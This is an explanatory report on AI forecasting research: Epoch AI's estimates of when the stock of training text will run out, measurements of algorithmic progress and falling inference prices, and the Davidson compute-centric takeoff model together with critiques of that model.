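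Epoch's researchers estimated the stock of ordinary online text in five ways. One method multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year, and another started from the monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their combined estimate was about 740 trillion words, with a 90% interval from about 70 trillion to 71 quadrillion. They had the least confidence in the methods behind the top of that range.

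High-quality text was harder to estimate because they had no measure of quality. They deferred to practitioners and looked at three well-known training sets, which were about half scraped web text, 15–20% books and 10–20% scientific papers, with smaller amounts of code and news. They then counted the world's digitized books, papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of an ideal training set, and estimated that there were 9 trillion words of high-quality text.

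Epoch projected the growth of training sets in two ways. The historical projection extended the past trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. The compute projection started from forecasts of affordable compute and applied the Chinchilla finding that the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute.

| Stock | Year exhausted, historical projection (90% interval) | Year exhausted, compute projection (90% interval) |
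|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

In the paper's abstract, the authors estimate that low-quality text will run out between 2030 and 2050, but in the conclusion they give 2030 to 2040. Their median estimate for the number of images online, 4.4 trillion, is below their own interval of 8.1 to 23 trillion. Five people commented on drafts. Epoch's list of funders shows no grant for the project, so Open Philanthropy's general support presumably paid for it.

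Epoch published a median date of 2024 for running out of good text, but its researchers did not expect much to happen that year. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary for Epoch's website, called its own assumptions unrealistic and reported a small staff poll, which gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, an early write-up, reported wide margins of error.

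### Why the date moved to 2028

In April 2024 Sevilla told Semafor that Epoch now expected enough public data to remain "five or six years from now". The same week, Stanford published its annual AI Index, which included Epoch's old estimate. The same six authors published the revised paper in June.

Epoch AI's researchers changed their minds because of two 2023 findings from experiments in training language models. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because the web is much larger than those collections, Epoch raised its estimate of the high-quality stock about fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss in performance, which Epoch counted as a further two- to fivefold increase.

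Villalobos and his colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of raw text, of which 10% to 40% is usable. Allowing for two to five training passes over that text gives roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which is Epoch's 90% interval. Its central estimate is 300 trillion, up from about 10 trillion in 2022. If use grows 2.4-fold a year, as the new paper projects, a stock 30 times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which almost exactly matches the shift in the projected date from 2024 to 2028. Epoch's 80% interval for the new date is 2026 to 2032.

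In 2022, Villalobos and his colleagues mistakenly took the training sets of the day as a guide to what counts as good text. Practitioners had chosen books and papers because those worked, and nobody had yet shown that better filtering would make ordinary web text work as well. The forecasters had listed better filters among the things that could prove them wrong. ML expertise reached the forecast through published papers, after a delay of about a year.

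Reviewers probably contributed less. Fortune (2024) described the 2022 version as a working paper and the new one as peer-reviewed for that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) thanked the conference's reviewers but didn't say what they had changed in response. Both decisive findings were public in 2023, so Epoch didn't need reviewers to discover them. The conference published the work as a position paper, a category for papers that argue a point of view, and the published version kept the range of 2026 to 2032.

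### Smaller models, more text

The 2028 date assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch's fuller calculation gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Many developers deliberately train on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla recipe calls for, which Epoch calls overtraining. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one on more text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 214 tokens per parameter, more than ten times Chinchilla's ratio. Epoch calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would exhaust the stock of training text by 2027, and by a factor of 100 as early as 2025.

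Epoch's records of training tokens per parameter show how hard it is to tell which case applies. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 248 tokens per parameter, but Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, or 400 per parameter active at a time.

Developers can also enlarge the model while keeping the amount of text fixed. Epoch estimated that this could deliver gains worth up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before performance levels off, though the models would cost more to run. The largest training run Epoch thought feasible by 2030, given power and chips, was 2 × 10^29 FLOP, only four times the run at which text would become scarce and well within that range. By these estimates, a shortage of text would make scaling less efficient by 2030 but need not stop it.

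### Checking the dates against the training sets

The 2022 forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Epoch's estimated stock of high-quality text, nine trillion words, is about 11 trillion tokens. Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, in March 2024, and Llama 3 followed a month later with 15 trillion. Training sets therefore reached the size of that stock in 2024, the year Epoch had named, but Epoch was wrong to think there was no good text beyond it.

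Epoch was also a little lucky. If training sets had kept growing 1.7-fold a year from the 2 trillion words of 2022, they would have reached 9 trillion only in late 2025. The published medians were earlier than the paper's central figures imply, but real training sets grew faster than the old trend.

The best evidence for judging the 2024 forecast is Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, which runs to August 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, a year after Llama 3, and trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That is 2.4 times as many as Llama 3, which matches the annual growth rate in the forecast. The large models that followed that summer used less text than Qwen3. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 16 trillion tokens, and Zhipu trained GLM 4.5 on 23 trillion.

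The table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than six times the figure for the smaller model released the same day. Without an explanation for the gap, it would be unwise to count gpt-oss-120b as having used half the world's stock. The table also mixes units, giving Llama 3's training set in tokens but that of Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, in words. This makes Falcon's training set look about a quarter smaller than it was.

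Epoch now says that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, on a trend that reaches back to the tiny academic datasets of 2010. The formula shows how much depends on the choice. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, training sets would match the stock in these years:

| Stock (tokens) | Growth 1.7× a year (2022 paper) | Growth 2.4× a year (2024 paper) | Growth 3.7× a year (later trend) |
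|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2027 | 2026 | 2025 |
| 300 trillion | 2029 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2032 | 2029 | 2027 |

Qwen3 would have needed about 55 trillion tokens to match the fastest rate, so the 2024 paper's figure looks like the better guide, at least for that first year.

How much of the stock is left depends on how repeated passes are counted. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 12% of Epoch's 300 trillion estimate, but that estimate assumes developers will use each text two to five times. Without the repeats, the usable web holds roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, of which Qwen3 used between 18% and 70%.

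Other experts still use much lower totals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, close to Epoch's abandoned figure. It describes models as approaching that limit, although DBRX was trained on more tokens than that two years earlier.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Epoch expected developers to find other sources of data before the text ran out. Messaging apps and closed social platforms might raise the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and his colleagues thought that using this data would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. Video is plentiful, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

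Synthetic data, which AI models generate, looked more promising. In 2024 Epoch judged that it reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. The main danger is model collapse, a loss of quality when models learn from the output of other models. Researchers have since tried to avoid this by keeping synthetic text close to human writing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes using a model to rephrase web pages into 486 billion tokens of new text, about 1% of the size of Qwen3's training set, for use alongside the original web data. Rephrasing also needs human text to start from, so it extends the existing supply much as training on the same text repeatedly does.

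Reinforcement learning changes the question more, because the model produces its own training data. It attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer has to supply environments, meaning the tasks, tools and checkers. In an Epoch newsletter, Barber and Denain describe environments as central to how the leading laboratories train, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains in capability to reinforcement learning, although laboratories continue to refine pre-training.

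In 2024 Epoch suggested that if data were becoming the bottleneck, companies would start spending more on data than on compute. Epoch estimated OpenAI's research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, compared with the $1 billion figure for data. The figures are for different companies, but the gap suggests that data spending had not overtaken compute spending.

Other kinds of training data may also become scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that expert demonstrations and environments built around human software depend on what people already know, so an AI that surpassed people would have to produce better data itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers the dispute over how much such problems would delay the fastest scenarios for AI progress.

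### Has data limited scaling?

Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, claimed in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted human knowledge "basically last year". In TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute linked this to a paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. If he meant Epoch's paper, 2026 was the early end of its range of estimates, two years before the median. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects Musk's claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for training a few months later.

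Researchers also build on the forecast as if it were settled. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) starts from projections of a shortage and states that compute is no longer the main bottleneck. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces Epoch's chart with the 2028 median unchanged.

The evidence from the models is ambiguous. Epoch attributed GPT-5's smaller training run to cheaper gains from post-training, but a company short of good text would have done the same. Outsiders cannot tell the two causes apart without knowing how well a larger pre-training run would have worked.

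Epoch does not seem to have scored its forecast. None of the ten latest analyses on its *Data Insights* page in mid-November 2026 covered the stock of text, though a list that short could easily miss an earlier review. The median date is still more than a year away. To score the forecast in 2028, Epoch will need to know how many tokens the largest training runs used and how often they repeated them, and the companies with the most capable models rarely publish either number.

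## Measuring algorithmic progress

Shortages of text, power or chips would slow AI less if developers kept getting more out of each FLOP. These gains are called algorithmic progress, which was the weakest input in Cotra's 2020 forecast. MIT researchers who worked with Epoch to estimate it have since found that much of the gain may depend on growing budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

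### Effective compute, worked through

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. "Algorithm" covers the whole training recipe, including the design of the network and the method for adjusting its parameters. If the old recipe needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. A run of *C* FLOP with the new recipe then has an effective compute of *f* × *C*.

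In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 15, or about 59%, of the growth. At these rates, physical compute doubles every 5.2 months, algorithmic efficiency every 7.6 months, and effective compute every 3.1 months.

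*Trends in AI* lists software efficiency as a driver of progress but gives no rate for it. Leaving the rate off a dashboard is defensible because the estimates differ widely.

### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study Cotra had relied on, measured progress against a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the target chosen. Old designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new algorithms seem to add little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. They calculated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 20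 days.

To avoid picking a target, they fitted a curve to published results, building on a dataset of 124 classifiers. Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped terms. One rises with training compute, the other with the number of training images, and both can also rise with the year of publication. The time in which algorithms double effective compute is then

doubling time = ln 2 × (effect of compute) ÷ (effect of one year)

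The central estimates of the two effects, 0.154 and 0.159, imply that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the data gave a mean doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval from about four to 25 months. A nine-month doubling time is about a 2.5-fold improvement a year, compared with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms. The share depends on the order in which one swaps an old model's year, compute and data for a new model's, so they averaged over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as Shapley values. Algorithms explained 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a classifier from a few years later, but only 41% to 44% from AlexNet to the largest models in the study. Across all pairs of models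 the share ranged from 25% to 71%, so no single percentage describes the whole field.

Hernandez commented on the paper, although it revised his own result. So did Neil Thompson, Epoch's adviser at MIT.

### Language models

Thompson then co-authored the 2024 study of language models, on which Epoch worked with his research group, MIT FutureTech. Besiroglu belonged to both organizations. The team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested another 25 themselves. All had scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text. About 231 had enough information to use, and the main analysis kept at most three per paper, which removed roughly 50 more.

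Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next token, *N* its number of parameters and *D* its number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The original formula has another term for the error that no model can remove, but their data could not pin it down, and including it barely changed the result. They then assumed that algorithmic progress makes every parameter and every token count for more, by a constant percentage each year. Since training compute is about 6*ND*, the two gains combine as

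1/*T*(compute) = 1/*T*(parameters) + 1/*T*(data)

where each *T* is a doubling time. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 21 months and the effective amount of data every 14 months (invented figures), effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Their estimate was also 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3, or 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. They had tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. When they looked only at models that did not use the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models, they could not rule out zero progress.

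These intervals make a large difference to forecasts. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 9-fold a year at the low end of the main interval and 32-fold at the high end. Over five years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of more than 500.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated that, from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had been worth about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute had grown about a million-fold. They cautioned that nobody had trained a model that matched an older one with 22,000 or even 10,000 times less compute, and that recent methods might do little at small scale. Their estimate of how much algorithms contributed to performance, 5% to 40%, was lower than for image classifiers.

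The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Hernandez commented on it too, along with Tom Davidson, Carl Shulman and others in forecasting.

### Larger runs and better methods arrive together

If every new model were both larger and better designed than the last, no statistical method could separate the effects of size and design. Estimates like Epoch's rely on models that break this pattern, such as a recent model trained on a small budget. Ho and colleagues listed this as a limitation, along with sparse data before 2017 and small differences in how people ran the tests. They also could not separate better use of data from better data.

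The correlation can also bias the result. For example, a team with an unusually good method may win a larger budget, so scale and quality rise together for reasons the formula leaves out. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this kind of bias could cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. If that applies to the 22,000-fold total, the annual rate over the eleven years would fall only from about 2.5-fold to 2-fold.

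Some methods also help only at scale. Suppose that error falls as compute to the power −0.10 with an old method and −0.13 with a new one (invented exponents). To match a new-method run of *C* FLOP, the old method needs compute in proportion to *C*^1.3, so the new method's advantage grows as *C*^0.3 and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who used five times as much training compute each year would then measure algorithmic progress of 1.6-fold a year, even if no one invented a new method.

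In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech trained models to measure the effect of individual algorithmic changes. They started with a small transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting parameters or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, cut it 7.9-fold at that scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested still left the total under 100-fold.

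To see what happened at larger scale, they compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy error level and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extended both curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and multiplied the gains:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
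|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| **Total** | **about 3,360-fold** |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose value grows with compute account for 88% of the total. Epoch's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times that total. Gundlach and colleagues think better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements could explain the difference.

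The annual rates are closer than those totals suggest. Gundlach and colleagues give 2.1-fold for their own estimate and 2.8-fold for Epoch's, although the 22,000-fold gain, which they spread over 2012 to 2023, works out at 2.5-fold a year. The two groups disagree much less about how quickly measured efficiency rose than about whether it would have risen without larger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Even with the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gains. Another weakness is that researchers have spent years learning to train transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they acknowledge. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain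 at only 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46, which shows how little the two methods agree on individual inventions.

If most of the gain does depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A forecaster who applies a rate measured against a 2012 design to a 2026 model may be projecting gains that no longer exist.

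Limits on chips or power would then slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that multiplying compute by a single algorithmic factor is the wrong model, but offers a different explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that work at a fixed size. A long period of flat compute would help show which explanation is right, but there has been none since deep learning took off.

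*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI itself, warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" the wrong name. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their work does not show whether that is true.

The MIT work is an outside check, but it is hard to call it independent, because Thompson is an author of both papers and Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, paid for the second. Still, the second paper cast doubt on the usual reading of the first, using training experiments, which Ho and colleagues had said would be better suited to measuring individual inventions.

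### Sixfold, 16-fold and 60-fold

Neither of these Epoch studies covers models released after 2023, and the language model study deliberately excludes post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, uses a broader measure. It places models on a common capability scale derived from many benchmarks, and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given point on that scale falls about sixfold a year. The range for that estimate is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

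They checked the result by grouping models of similar capability and looking for later ones that needed less compute. They also grouped models with similar compute and looked for rising capability. The second comparison gave a median gain of 0.4 units a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6. Such direct comparisons can be badly wrong when release dates are close together. If two equally capable models appear a month apart and the later one used a fifth of the compute, annualizing the difference gives a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

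The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once another developer has reached it. The median of its estimates across capability levels is 16-fold a year, well below the figure in the title. For the following year, the author expected perhaps 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

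Matching a leader is easier than getting ahead. Followers know that the result is possible, can often read how the leader did it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up progress is therefore a better indicator of how soon a capability will spread to smaller companies than of how fast the best models will improve. A commenter on the full LessWrong post argued that the estimate was too high even as a measure of catching up, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have seen the questions. The commenter added that newer models also reason at greater length, which reduces training compute but uses more compute for every answer. The author accepted the first point as an important limitation but replied that reasoning is itself algorithmic progress.

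| Estimate | Compute needed for what | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | A given accuracy on images | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues | A given error in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, compared with LSTMs, at the scale of notable models | 2.1× | None given |
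| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | A given level across benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | A capability others have already reached | 16× (median) | 2–200× (for the next year) |

The threefold figure cited in most discussions measures progress in predicting text. It is the best-documented estimate, but text prediction is the ability furthest from what users now pay for. The sixfold estimate is a closer measure of useful ability, but its range is so wide that it rules out very little.

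### The price of a fixed score

On 28 September 2026, Epoch AI announced an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen 47% a quarter over three years. The estimate, made by Roodman and Emberson in "The plunging price of thought", compounds to a fall of about 13-fold a year. Stewart reported that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, explains Roodman and Emberson's method. They took five benchmarks in mathematics, science, chess and puzzle games, found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, and calculated its cost per question, counting all the tokens it used. One of OpenAI's o3 models, released in the first half of 2025, could answer about 81% of a set of doctoral-level science questions for $0.30 each. Less than 18 months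 later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 each. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *LLM inference price trends*, measured the price per token and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Cost per question is a better measure, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes long chains of reasoning.

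Roodman and Emberson measured the cost of using a finished model, while the estimates in the table concern the compute needed to train one. Falling prices are easy to mistake for algorithmic progress because both mean that a fixed level of performance takes fewer resources, but usage costs and training compute can move in opposite directions. Overtraining a small model, for example, uses more training compute so that each answer costs less to produce.

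Prices also reflect hardware costs and profit margins. *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves nearly ninefold a year for everything else, such as smaller models, faster software for running them and thinner margins. "Price of Progress", another 2025 paper led by Gundlach, tried to remove the effects of hardware and profit by looking only at open models, where competition keeps margins low, and dividing the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, this gave about threefold a year. The post compares that result with Epoch's eight-month halving time and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it appears, because one figure comes from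 prices, one from text prediction and one from an executive's impression.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, the price of achieving a given score was falling 66% a quarter when a model first reached it and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and fivefold a year. Profit margins may explain much of the early fall. Roodman and Emberson suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, though they did not test this. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of producing the answers need not be falling as fast as their price.

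The data also covers a short period. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, it starts in 2023, and the earlier part of Epoch's price curve is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. A rate of thirteenfold a year compounds to about 2,200-fold over the three measured years, but several hundred thousand-fold over the five years on the chart.

Price trends are the right evidence for disputes about what users will pay. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, argued that scaling reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models write longer answers, so the cost of using them becomes a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly and that there was little data on how reinforcement learning scales. But a forecaster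 who used the same 13-fold rate in place of threefold algorithmic progress would project effective training compute to grow 65-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and after five years the forecast would be about 1,500 times too high.

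## Models of AI takeoff and of when human-level AI arrives

A forecast of human-level AI requires estimates of how fast compute and algorithms will improve, how much effective compute it would take to train such an AI, and how much AI would speed up its own development along the way. Epoch worked on the last two in 2023. It wrote the software for a takeoff model that Tom Davidson had designed at Open Philanthropy, and two of its researchers proposed a way to estimate the compute requirement without comparing models to brains.

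### How Davidson's takeoff model works

Cotra's report projected budgets, chips and algorithms without accounting for how AI itself might improve them. Davidson (2023) added this feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Automating the first 20% would add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

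The model starts from a product of three quantities:

effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson estimated the first two from past research spending. Each doubling of cumulative research has produced roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, so if cumulative software research grows 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year. For the third, he assumed that world spending on AI chips doubles every three years and that companies devote a fast-growing share of those chips to the largest run, up to a cap. In his model, investment speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, when, in his phrase, the world "wakes up" to AI's value.

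Davidson then estimated how much work an AI could do given the compute used to train it. In his central scenario, 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 produces one that can do all of them. He called this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap. The evidence for its size is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

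If AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the rest, which speeds up research by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed-up. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *x*)^3. Automating half of research tasks would make research between two and eight times as fast. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, works out which tasks AI can now do, and uses the resulting faster research and larger economy to calculate the next step.

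| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at half an order a year, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with automation and Davidson's central inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |
| The same, with a median training requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 | 1.7 |

Davidson expected AI to go from matching people at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had been wrong to describe this sort of takeoff as slow, because progress can be gradual and still very fast.

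### What Epoch's simulations showed

Epoch turned Davidson's equations into working code, ran the simulations and wrote a mathematical description of the model. It also built a website where readers can enter their own values and see how spending, chips, software and economic output change, and introduced it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch put the code in a public repository and invited people to report problems.

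In a Monte Carlo analysis, the team ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same training requirements. Among runs that reached full automation this century, takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median takeoff lasted three years, compared with five in the central scenario, partly because the team redrew most inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

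Epoch also moved each input from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. By Davidson's reading, the four that mattered most for the speed of takeoff were:

1. the compute needed to train human-level AI;
2. the effective FLOP gap;
3. the penalty for having many researchers work at once;
4. how much software improves as research accumulates.

Epoch's databases do not measure either of the top two inputs, so better figures for chips or training budgets, which the institute is best at producing, would narrow the forecast only a little. Epoch called this test "superficial", and varying one input at a time does miss effects that appear only when several change together.

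In the simulations, for a fixed training requirement, a wider gap also made takeoff slower but brought human-level AI sooner, because weaker but useful systems arrived earlier and helped with the research. This trade-off is hard to see from the equations.

Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years. He called this conservative, since most measurements in specific fields gave one to two years, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring human-level AI two to five years sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch had already estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months for image classifiers, so the model Epoch was running had a much slower rate of progress than its own research suggested. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch's later data showed, investment alone would close a gap of four orders of magnitude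 in about four years instead of eight, as long as spending kept up.

Davidson credited Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. He thanked 27 people for feedback, a group that leaned toward forecasting, AI safety and economics and included Cotra, Paul Christiano, and the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec. He presented a draft at GovAI in March 2023, three months before publication, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Kannegieter, an outside reader, gave him a review with five arguments for longer timelines, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson, and its general support presumably covered Epoch's share of the work, since Epoch lists no separate grant for it.

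The model leaves out the supply of data, delays in putting AI to use, and sudden jumps in ability. Davidson raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points to allow for jumps, and otherwise made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for delays. His own median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of more than 20.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

The feedback in Davidson's model depends on AI adding to the number of researchers. Doubling that number less than doubles progress because some researchers will duplicate each other's work, a penalty that ranked third in the sensitivity test. Phil Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a penalty of this kind is not enough. In the standard growth models, each doubling of research effort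 speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many doublings have come before, so a large enough research force could make progress arbitrarily fast.

If 100 times as many researchers made progress 10 times as fast (an invented figure), a standard model would predict that 10,000 times as many would make it 100 times as fast. But if existing tools can coordinate only 1,000 times as many, the remaining nine-tenths of the researchers add nothing, and progress is only about 32 times as fast.

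Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers will double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is limited by either the supply of research inputs or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer.

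Whether automated research leads to explosive growth then depends on how fast that technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with research inputs, the standard models are right.
- If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

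Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot be divided without limit. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier steps, and extra chips do not shorten the wait. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AIs would be better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but he thinks there would still be a limit.

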